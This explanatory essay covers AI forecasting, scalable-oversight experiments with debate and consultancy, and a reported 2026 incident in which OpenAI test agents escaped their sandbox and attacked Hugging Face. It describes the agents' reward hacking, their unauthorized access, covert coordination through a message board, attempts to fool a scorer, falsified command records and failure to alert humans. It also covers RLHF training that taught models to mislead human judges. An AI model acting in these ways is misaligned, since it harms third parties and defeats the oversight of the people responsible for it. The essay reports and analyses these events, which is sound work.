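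*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster AI progress in 2025 than occurred. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue, though, was slightly higher than predicted.

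The figure of 65 per cent depends on some debatable choices. The AI Futures Project averaged over categories of prediction. The mean of the individual predictions is higher, at 75 per cent, and the median is 84, because nearly half of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The scenario's graph of how long a programming task AI systems can complete also contained an error. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace on the published graph but 104 per cent of the pace in the model behind it. The AI Futures Project was also grading its own work, though it reported several results that count against it.

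If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the scenario's leap from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They moved their own expected dates later during 2025.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses a more cautious forecast that its author made in mid-January. The forecast was for the length of software task that AI systems would be able to complete half of the time by the end of the year. By early March, it already looked too low.

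Forecasters evidently don't share a single bias that one could correct for. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the experts' forecasts were far below those of the heads of AI companies.

### From test scores to effects

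Epoch AI's forecasters predicted AI systems' test scores better than their effects in the world, which can't be worked out from test scores alone. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

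They also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. This alone doesn't prove them wrong, since events with a 30 per cent chance often happen. But their written reasons show that they wrongly expected that models couldn't give people with only basic training enough help to raise the rating. Many also argued, apparently correctly, that models would have trouble coming up with truly new threats, but the rating could rise without that.

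Even the effects of existing systems can be hard to judge. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* estimated how much AI tools were speeding up AI research in early 2025. A later randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that open-source programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of that time. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of the year was only about as high as its original estimate for the beginning. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project (2026) suggests that the scenario's low grade on this point is arguably unfair. The tools did improve over the year, but *AI 2027* had overestimated how much they were already speeding up research when the scenario began.

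## Experiments in checking answers from a system that knows more

Even a user who knows how well AI systems score on tests has to judge for herself whether a particular answer is right, often on a subject the system knows better than she does. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably evaluate a stronger AI system. Most of these methods work only if checking an answer is easier than finding it.

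### When checking is easier than finding

Suppose someone wants to write 8,633 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. She could divide it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed at the twenty-fourth, 89. If a machine gives her the answer, 89 × 97, she can check it with one multiplication, without trusting the machine or knowing how it found the factors. Nobody has published a practical way to factor the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each using today's computers, but any laptop can multiply two proposed factors in an instant.

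A judge can sometimes check a claim by asking questions, even if she could never verify it alone. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover, and chooses some questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them. Suppose a wine merchant claims that two wines are different, but they taste the same to the judge. She chooses one by tossing a coin where he can't see it, pours him a glass and asks which wine it is. If he can't tell them apart, his chance of naming twenty glasses in a row correctly is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. If he names all twenty correctly, and only the taste could have helped him, she can be practically certain that the wines differ.

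But she can't learn from the glasses which wine is better, and most questions people bring to an AI system are more like that one. She can't confirm that a chess move is best without ruling out the others. To find a single mistake in a long legal analysis, she might have to redo the whole analysis. The ability to do a task also doesn't guarantee the ability to spot errors in it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs, although they could write correct programs for the same problems.

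### Letting a second system find the mistake

Suppose an accountant has added up 1,000 invoices and got the wrong total. A judge who has no time to add them up again could ask a second accountant, who gets a different total. She then asks the first accountant for separate totals for the first 500 invoices and the last 500. If these add up to his wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong. The second accountant says which, and the judge asks the first to split that half in the same way. After ten splits they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read.

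In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems in a similar way, drawing on the theory of interactive proofs. In *debate*, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, say the proposal's core premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for a single answer and the judge can often question it.

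The premise holds for the accountants because the judge can read an invoice. If their dispute depended on the meaning of a word in a language she doesn't speak, and she had no dictionary, she would be like Goldman's novice listening to two experts. The second accountant also has to be able to find the error. In some long arguments neither side can find the flaw, and theorists have proposed new debate rules for these *obfuscated arguments*.

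Carro and colleagues report that the first experiments with human judges gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debate worked better than consultancy when only the debaters could read the text. Those debates could have helped the judge by telling her what was in the text, so they are weaker evidence that she can evaluate reasoning beyond her own.

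### What people gained from an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simpler method than debate. They proposed testing oversight on tasks that specialists can do but that neither the participants nor the AI system can do reliably alone, so that the specialists' answers can be used to check the participants' judgments. Participants could chat with a language model that was often wrong while they answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and a time-limited version of QuALITY, a reading test on long texts. With the model's help, they did substantially better than either they or the model did alone.

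This result was encouraging, but people can score higher than a model without spotting any of its mistakes. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A person knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest, so she gets about 55 right. The model gets 70 per cent right, both on the questions she knows and on the others. If she answers the 40 herself and copies the model's answers to the other 60, she gets 40 + 42 = 82. This strategy would stop helping once the model also knew those 40 answers.

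Recchia and colleagues analysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment and found some evidence that people had done this on MMLU. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model had exposed its errors, one might expect longer conversations to have led to correct answers more often.

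However, hard questions could produce the same pattern. A person confused by a question will ask more about it and still be more likely to get it wrong, even if asking helps. The explanation also doesn't account for half of the original result, because the reading test showed no link between conversation length and accuracy. People and the model may have had complementary skills on that test.

Recchia and colleagues summarise a broader review, by other researchers, of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Its findings fit the idea that people need something of their own to contribute. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination typically beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

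### Questions that neither knowledge nor conversation settled

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions to which participants could contribute little. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, an OpenAI model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They guessed first, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes, and answered again.

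The participants' accuracy rose from 55 per cent, slightly better than guessing, to 71 per cent. But the model alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Across their 768 answers, that would have given them 576 right instead of about 545. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, so they must have answered roughly 100 of the questions it got right incorrectly.

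Whether overruling a system helps can therefore depend on how often the system is right. These participants corrected about 38 per cent of the model's wrong answers and changed about 18 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, they would have improved on a model that was right less than about two-thirds of the time. With a model right 90 per cent of the time, they would have been right only about 78 per cent of the time.

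The 72 successes show some skill in checking. In 40 of them, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when asked directly. The rest included slips, failed attempts and one person who looked the answer up. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions will be less useful with a model whose mistakes are consistent.

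Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a very short form of debate. Their final score was 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, which is what one would hope for from debate, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned to test this, so the result needs repeating.

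### Approval is not accuracy

In these experiments, nobody had trained the model to convince the people judging it, but developers often do something close to that. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that get high ratings. If the raters can't tell whether an answer is right, the training may reward one that only looks right.

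Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used a standard version of the training and did not set out to make the model misleading. People had between about three and ten minutes to judge whether answers were correct. After the training, the model was no better at questions about long texts or at programming problems, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent for the reading questions and 18.3 per cent for the programming problems.

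A developer who looked only at the ratings would think such a model had improved. Suppose it answers 50 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training, and judges accept all the correct answers. If they also accept 20 wrong answers before training and 30 afterwards, the model's approval rate rises from 70 to 80 per cent while its accuracy stays at 50 per cent.

Pressure to convince the judge may have a different effect in a debate, where the other side is trying to do the same. Carro and colleagues report that in the 2024 experiments with hidden texts, debaters optimised to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. In the same experiments, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate, because the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

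### Twenty minutes of research

Judges who had only a few minutes might do better with more time and access to other sources. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had already completed a small version of the task reliably. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on much the same topics as before. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the web for about twenty minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time, and participants again knew only that it was right most of the time.

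For one question, participants had to decide which of two Lojban sentences correctly translated a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 explained that the word in one sentence meant "cry" and the word in the other meant "scream". A participant who had never heard of Lojban could look up both words. Half of the participants also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4, which for this question included what each word meant.

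Participants with the list got 73 per cent of the questions right and those without it 74 per cent, so the list did not help. In the first wave, participants with the list did slightly worse. In the second, after the researchers added a $15 bonus for each right answer and changed some instructions, the two groups did not reliably differ. Experts thought that only about 40 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions would be useful to a non-expert.

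After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a participant who confirms three of them may become more confident in the conclusion, even though the mistake is in a statement they didn't check. *Automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to contrary information, would make this worse.

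If people interpret evidence correctly, it should on average lower their confidence in a false answer. The rise in confidence therefore suggests that something went wrong, but the cause might not be bias. GPT-4 may have made its mistakes on the same questions where a quick search misleads everyone. Comparing how people did on those questions with and without seeing GPT-4's answer could separate the two explanations.

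Recchia and colleagues had ten people answer the questions with web searches and no AI. This group averaged 73 per cent, about the same as the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two of the ten got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than anyone who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others got 24 and 28, fewer than nearly everyone who saw them. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would get 36. Its answers may have helped people who were weak at research and held back those who were strong, although ten people are too few to establish this.

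### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Participants in the Lojban study had no reason to care which answer was right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to decide whether factual claims about the disease were true. A judge with mainstream views could still get a claim wrong. For example, someone who believes that masks work might reject the true claim that home-made cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones.

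The judges first gave their own answer and then took part in a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o, which could cite scientific sources. In a debate, one copy argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In a consultancy, the researchers decided which side GPT-4o would take, so it was defending the right answer only about half of the time. The judges could ask questions in both formats. After 448 sessions of each kind, the percentages of correct answers were:

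| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate clearly did better overall. Its advantage was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptical judges, though the latter could easily be chance (p = 0.2). But when Rahman and colleagues accounted for the same people judging many claims, they found no reliable evidence that the advantage differed between the two groups (p = 0.13).

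The overall result for consultancy combines two large, opposite effects. Before the consultancy, judges were right about 61 or 62 per cent of the time, whether the consultant went on to defend the right answer or the wrong one. Afterwards, they were right about 84 per cent of the time when it had defended the right answer and 37 per cent when it had defended the wrong one, based on combining the figures that Rahman and colleagues give for different kinds of session. Consultancy did badly overall because GPT-4o was wrong in half of the sessions. If it had been right in three-quarters of them and judges had reacted in the same way, judges would have been right about 72 per cent of the time, slightly more often than after a debate.

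Debate also gave judges a better sense of when they might be wrong. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had said 50 per cent every time.

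### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which lay people would have only weak opinions, such as nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of organs. Their five experiments used answers from 507 participants. In one, 92 people each chose between two statements. One pair was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research and then gave up. Participants then read a debate of three short rounds, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and chose again.

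Among the people who read debates, the number who chose the right statement rose from 38 to 53, or from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen had switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four had switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single copy of Claude, which defended a statement the researchers had assigned to it. Their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among the debate readers.

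The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If 92 people guessed at random, at least 53 would be right about 9 per cent of the time. Participants also started below 50 per cent, partly because Carro and colleagues had written plausible false statements. When more people are wrong than right, even random switching will produce more corrections than new errors. But 19 of the 23 people who switched corrected themselves, compared with the 13 or 14 expected from random switching, so the debates probably did help. Many people with a false belief about the general topic changed their minds, but this group's final accuracy was still only 44 per cent.

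The comparison with consultancy is less certain than the two results suggest. People who read debates finished nine points ahead of people who questioned a consultant, but a gap that size could easily be chance in groups this small. Most of debate's advantage comes from how much its readers improved, and they had started ten points lower than the consultancy group.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, which is possible, but their experiment doesn't establish it. They had 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same general topic. Participants got 58.4 per cent right, compared with 50.6 per cent on their original question. After correction for the number of tests, this result was not distinguishable from guessing (p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues also argue that accuracy was about the same in the two debate experiments.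 But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 13 points worse on related questions to 15 points better, so there could have been a substantial loss or none.

### Why three judges can be better than one

The highest accuracy came from combining judges' answers. After 216 people had read debates, Carro and colleagues sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1 per cent of the groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When the votes of more confident judges counted for more, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

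Arithmetic explains much of the benefit of voting. If three judges are each right 58 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

0.58³ + 3 × 0.58² × 0.42 ≈ 0.62

The same formula gives a group accuracy of 38 per cent if each judge is right 42 per cent of the time, so voting lowers accuracy when judges are right less than half the time. A debate that raises judges' accuracy from just below 50 per cent to just above it will therefore look more effective if they vote in groups than if they are scored individually.

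Weighting judgments by confidence can help if confident judges are right more often. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read debates were right 61 per cent of the time overall and 75 per cent of the time when they gave a confidence of at least 85, which they did in only about a quarter of judgments. Talking in small groups for a few minutes after reading a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

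Weaker AI models could judge many more debates than people could. But while debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 per cent, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps mainly by supplying information the judge lacks. A judge that already knows most of the answers gains little from debate and can still be persuaded to abandon a correct one.

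### Comparing judges with simple deference

These experiments seem to disagree about whether people can check a system that knows more, but they gave judges very different tasks:

| Experiment | Did the judge know which answer the system favoured? | How often was the system right? | What did the judge have to go on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Yes, if she asked | Less often than people who used it | Her own knowledge |
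| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | Yes, if she asked | 75% | Very little knowledge of the topics |
| Recchia and colleagues, research | Yes | 75% | The web |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | No, researchers chose its side | About 50% | Her own beliefs about COVID-19 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | No, researchers chose its side | 50% by design | Weak opinions |

In the debates, one side was always right and the judge did not know which answer the system would have given if asked directly.

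When researchers choose which side the consultant argues, people who always believe it have an accuracy of about 50 per cent, which a good method should easily beat. In *open consultancy*, which is closer to how people use AI systems, the system chooses its own answer, so people who always believe it match the system's own accuracy. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped people do better than open consultancy with a modern frontier model. The debates with Claude don't provide one, because Carro and colleagues also assigned their consultant's side.

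Participants in that experiment would probably have done very well by deferring to an AI system. Carro and colleagues did not report Claude Opus 4.5's own accuracy on the questions, but the weaker models they used as judges averaged about 80 per cent before reading any debate. A participant who copied an answer from one of those models would have been right more often than people were after a debate or groups were after a weighted vote.

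Debate can still be useful. People most need to check a system when they have reason to doubt that its answer is honest or correct, and deference offers no protection in those cases. Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100. A judge who catches half of its errors but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of its right answers will be right about 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if she always deferred. Her checking is still preferable if one undetected error could be disastrous and a needless objection does little harm.

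Judges outside the laboratory will also often know, or guess, which answer the system favours. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone hired to check whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' aims. She may expect the claim to be true because the model is right about so much else, and because her employer would like it to be. A debate may help her less than it would help a judge who has no idea which answer the system favours.

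An earlier experiment came closer to this situation, though its judges were weak AI models. The stronger system chose its own answer, and another copy of the system argued against that answer. Recchia and colleagues report that the judges were more accurate than in open consultancy when the system had chosen wrongly but less accurate when it had chosen correctly, with no consistent advantage overall.

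## AI agents whose conduct surprised their developers

Researchers who study how people check AI answers choose the questions and usually know the right answers. Developers who let AI agents work for days on difficult tasks know much less about what will happen, and in 2026 some agents did things their developers had not expected.

A surprise can concern an act, an outcome or a goal. Suppose a homeowner hires a plumber to fix a leak. She may be surprised that he takes up the floor in another room, leaves the kitchen flooded or has been looking through her desk. His search of the desk should worry her most, because it is evidence of what he might do on any other job.

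### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a *flag*, data that proves it got in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be closed off from the internet, but could fetch software from an internal service. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

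Instead, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through that service, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some got out onto the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of parts of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

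The attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face announced it three days later without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July.

### What the agents were after

METR found that before the attack began, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says this took them less than four hours. Their motive therefore seems less simple than it did in late July, when Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

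The agents wrote in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had obtained a flag in the wrong way. So instead of simply submitting these flags, they spent much of the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

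- information about the scorer, or access to it: 97
- a solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it: 89
- shared infrastructure or login details: 66
- exploring in case something useful turned up: 44
- helping other agents: 21

When the model had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent could also have wanted the records for clues about the scorer. The figures support METR's conclusion but also show that the earlier account was partly right. OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test, but the accounts differ on how the agents thought the attack would help.

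The agents were trying to fool a scorer that would check how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. They could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. An observer who knew this and assumed that the agents were instrumentally efficient would have predicted that they would submit the flags and leave Hugging Face alone, since the attack was far more trouble and gained them nothing. To predict the attack, she would also have needed to know that the agents mistakenly believed their methods would be checked.

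It is also unclear whether the agents achieved their goal. OpenAI writes that they completed their objectives, but METR says that they had found no general way past the supposed scorer by 13 July. Many stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, and METR doesn't know whether they would have succeeded. In chess, the safest forecast about a stronger player is that it will win, but a forecast that these agents would cheat their way to a pass might have been wrong.

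### Sacrifices for other agents

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Such an agent would have left the risky experiments to others and used their results, but METR didn't notice any agents doing this.

The agents' willingness to help is more likely than their cheating to reflect a surprising goal. However, many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, so they had little to lose. One agent that still hoped to pass dropped a risky experiment after estimating that it had under a 5 per cent chance of being useful and perhaps over a 20 per cent chance of harming its own task. OpenAI also trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks this training led them to cooperate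 through unofficial channels too.

The agents' restraint was also uneven. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but most took part anyway. Yet when one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulating a person, and the first dropped the idea. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it did so. If 1,200 employees found colleagues breaking into another company, one would expect at least one of them to tell a manager. Anyone who expected the agents to behave similarly would have predicted that OpenAI would hear about the attack much sooner.

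### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI's report describes similar behaviour two months earlier. On 8 May, during training, an agent needed online documents it could not reach, so it tried to break into the internal software service to get them. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file, and other agents soon began to answer such notes. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

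On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents taking ExploitGym. The staff on duty traced the activity to the test and to the agents' messages, and advised that there was no need to stop. A week later, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed, and investigators found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness, replaced the service and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

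OpenAI's decisions to let the test continue in June and restart it in July were implicit forecasts, because they make sense only if staff thought serious trouble was unlikely. Both decisions came before the attack, so hindsight can't have altered them. But they don't show whether staff thought the chance of trouble was 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In early July, the incident response staff did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other staff had seen it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. The attack therefore surprised OpenAI partly because what some employees knew had not reached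 the people making decisions.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the company had already seen impossible tasks and messages together in May and had trained the models to be persistent. It also found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that they sometimes earned a reward for it. Agents had already used other people's Hugging Face login details in May, so the July incident differed mainly in scale.

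### Superior ability, a faulty test or sheer numbers

The developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. They didn't mean to include such tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is usable. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, the unsolved ones were about 47 times as likely to come up:

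(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

This fits the argument that agents with almost any goal will seek extra access when they need it, since agents with solvable tasks had little reason to seek it. But agents with impossible tasks also work for longer, which gives them more time to come across the messages. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they worked.

The sandbox was also less secure than its name suggests. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited nuclear plants, told Booth that a system connected to a service for downloading software isn't truly sealed off. The OpenAI employee said the company monitored agents doing internal work but did not, by default, monitor models being tested.

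The number of agents matters too. OpenAI had started tens of thousands, and someone who understood a single agent perfectly could still have failed to predict what they would do together. Suppose there were 20,000, and each had one chance in 5,000 of trying to leave a message for another. A developer who predicted that a particular agent would not try would almost certainly be right, but the probability that at least one would try is 1 − (4,999/5,000)^20,000, or about 98 per cent. Once one agent has left a message, others can find it and copy the method. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

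The faulty test gave the agents a reason to look for a way out of the sandbox, but they also needed skill to find one. They discovered weaknesses that the software's developers had not known about, and weaker agents given the same impossible tasks would probably have got stuck inside.

The incident happened under test conditions, so it is also limited evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own product and knew by then what to look for.

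### Working out afterwards what happened

Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them too long to read in full, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. The same model had powered about one in twenty of the agents in the attack.

METR says that this help was often unreliable. In one case, an agent had tried to slip a harmful change into Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked the model to review the case again, it replied that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious. METR did not catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

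The records were not fully reliable either, because in about 7 per cent of them an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but METR can't rule out better-hidden cases. METR substantially revised its report after each of its two return visits, as OpenAI supplied more records. People may therefore know that agents broke into a company and still be unsure, weeks later, what the agents were trying to do.

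### People who saw it coming

In *reward hacking*, an AI system finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task as its developers intended. OpenAI calls this a long-standing problem found in all current frontier language models, and cites its own work on it from a decade earlier. METR had found in its May 2026 risk report that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years and that others had often dismissed their warnings as alarmist.

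These warnings correctly predicted the kind of goal the agents would pursue. OpenAI could also have used them to work out what to guard against, since an agent that can't solve its task honestly will probably look for another way to pass. But they did not predict which company the agents would attack, or that hundreds of agents would cooperate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Platformer, wrote that readers would have dismissed METR's findings as "too on the nose" if someone had posted them as a story.

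A vague warning is also easier to get right. "Some agent will cheat on some test" was practically certain to come true, so it deserves less credit than a forecast that agents would break into another company by the end of 2026. Someone who predicted such a break-in by the end of each year, starting in 2016, would have been wrong ten times before being right.

### Which surprises become public

Developers have reported other incidents, usually in less detail. According to Booth, Anthropic disclosed in April that its model Mythos had gained unauthorized access during internal use. The company found out when one of its researchers received an email from the model. Booth doesn't say whether the model had been told to try to get out, so it's unclear whether its goal was surprising or only its success. The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it announced that it had shut down another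 internal system that had escaped its sandbox. METR, citing the UK AI Security Institute, mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

A list of such cases can't show how often developers are surprised. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and correctly gives each a 1 per cent chance of a serious surprise. About ten tests will produce one, and if the developer reports only those, readers won't see the roughly 990 that went as expected. They may conclude that the developer can't predict its agents, even though its forecasts were calibrated.

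Some serious incidents also stay secret. New laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so OpenAI did not have to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called that attack the first publicly known case of its kind. Willison (2026) has since reported that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, in May, and that the company did not disclose it.

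Companies also have some control over how an incident looks. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, complained that the early accounts made both companies look good. OpenAI could show off a frighteningly capable model while appearing responsible, which is more flattering than admitting to impossible tasks and an insecure sandbox. Its August report admits to both, so this suspicion fits the first announcements better than the later evidence. METR took no payment for its investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that its wish to keep developers cooperating affected some editing decisions.

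Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. A written request for a missing file seems ominous to anyone who knows what happened in July, but in May it was one oddity among a huge number of training records, most of which led to nothing. OpenAI found many of the early examples only after the attack, when it knew what to search for. The events of early July are harder to excuse this way, because agents had taken control of an internal service, which was serious regardless of what happened next.

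The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the behaviour appeared unexpectedly and whether particular training runs had encouraged it. METR's investigation did not cover the training, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for that information. It would help if developers wrote down, before each test, how likely they thought it was that an agent would reach the internet, contact another agent or enter another company's systems. After a few hundred tests, researchers could compare those probabilities with the results, including the tests in which the agent did none of these things.

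## How fiction portrays minds greater than the author's

Novelists had to decide what a greater mind would do long before AI agents surprised their developers. Their task is in one way harder than a forecaster's, because they usually have to write some of what the greater mind does. A forecaster can predict that Stockfish will win a chess game without naming any of its moves.

### The story nobody could write

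Vernor Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about connecting a mind to a machine, in 1962, during his last year of high school, and it was published four years later. According to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), *cyborgs* (beings that are part machine) in earlier stories either had stronger bodies or doubted who they were. An author can describe a man lifting a car without being able to lift one, but greater intelligence is harder to describe because the character's thoughts have to come from the author.

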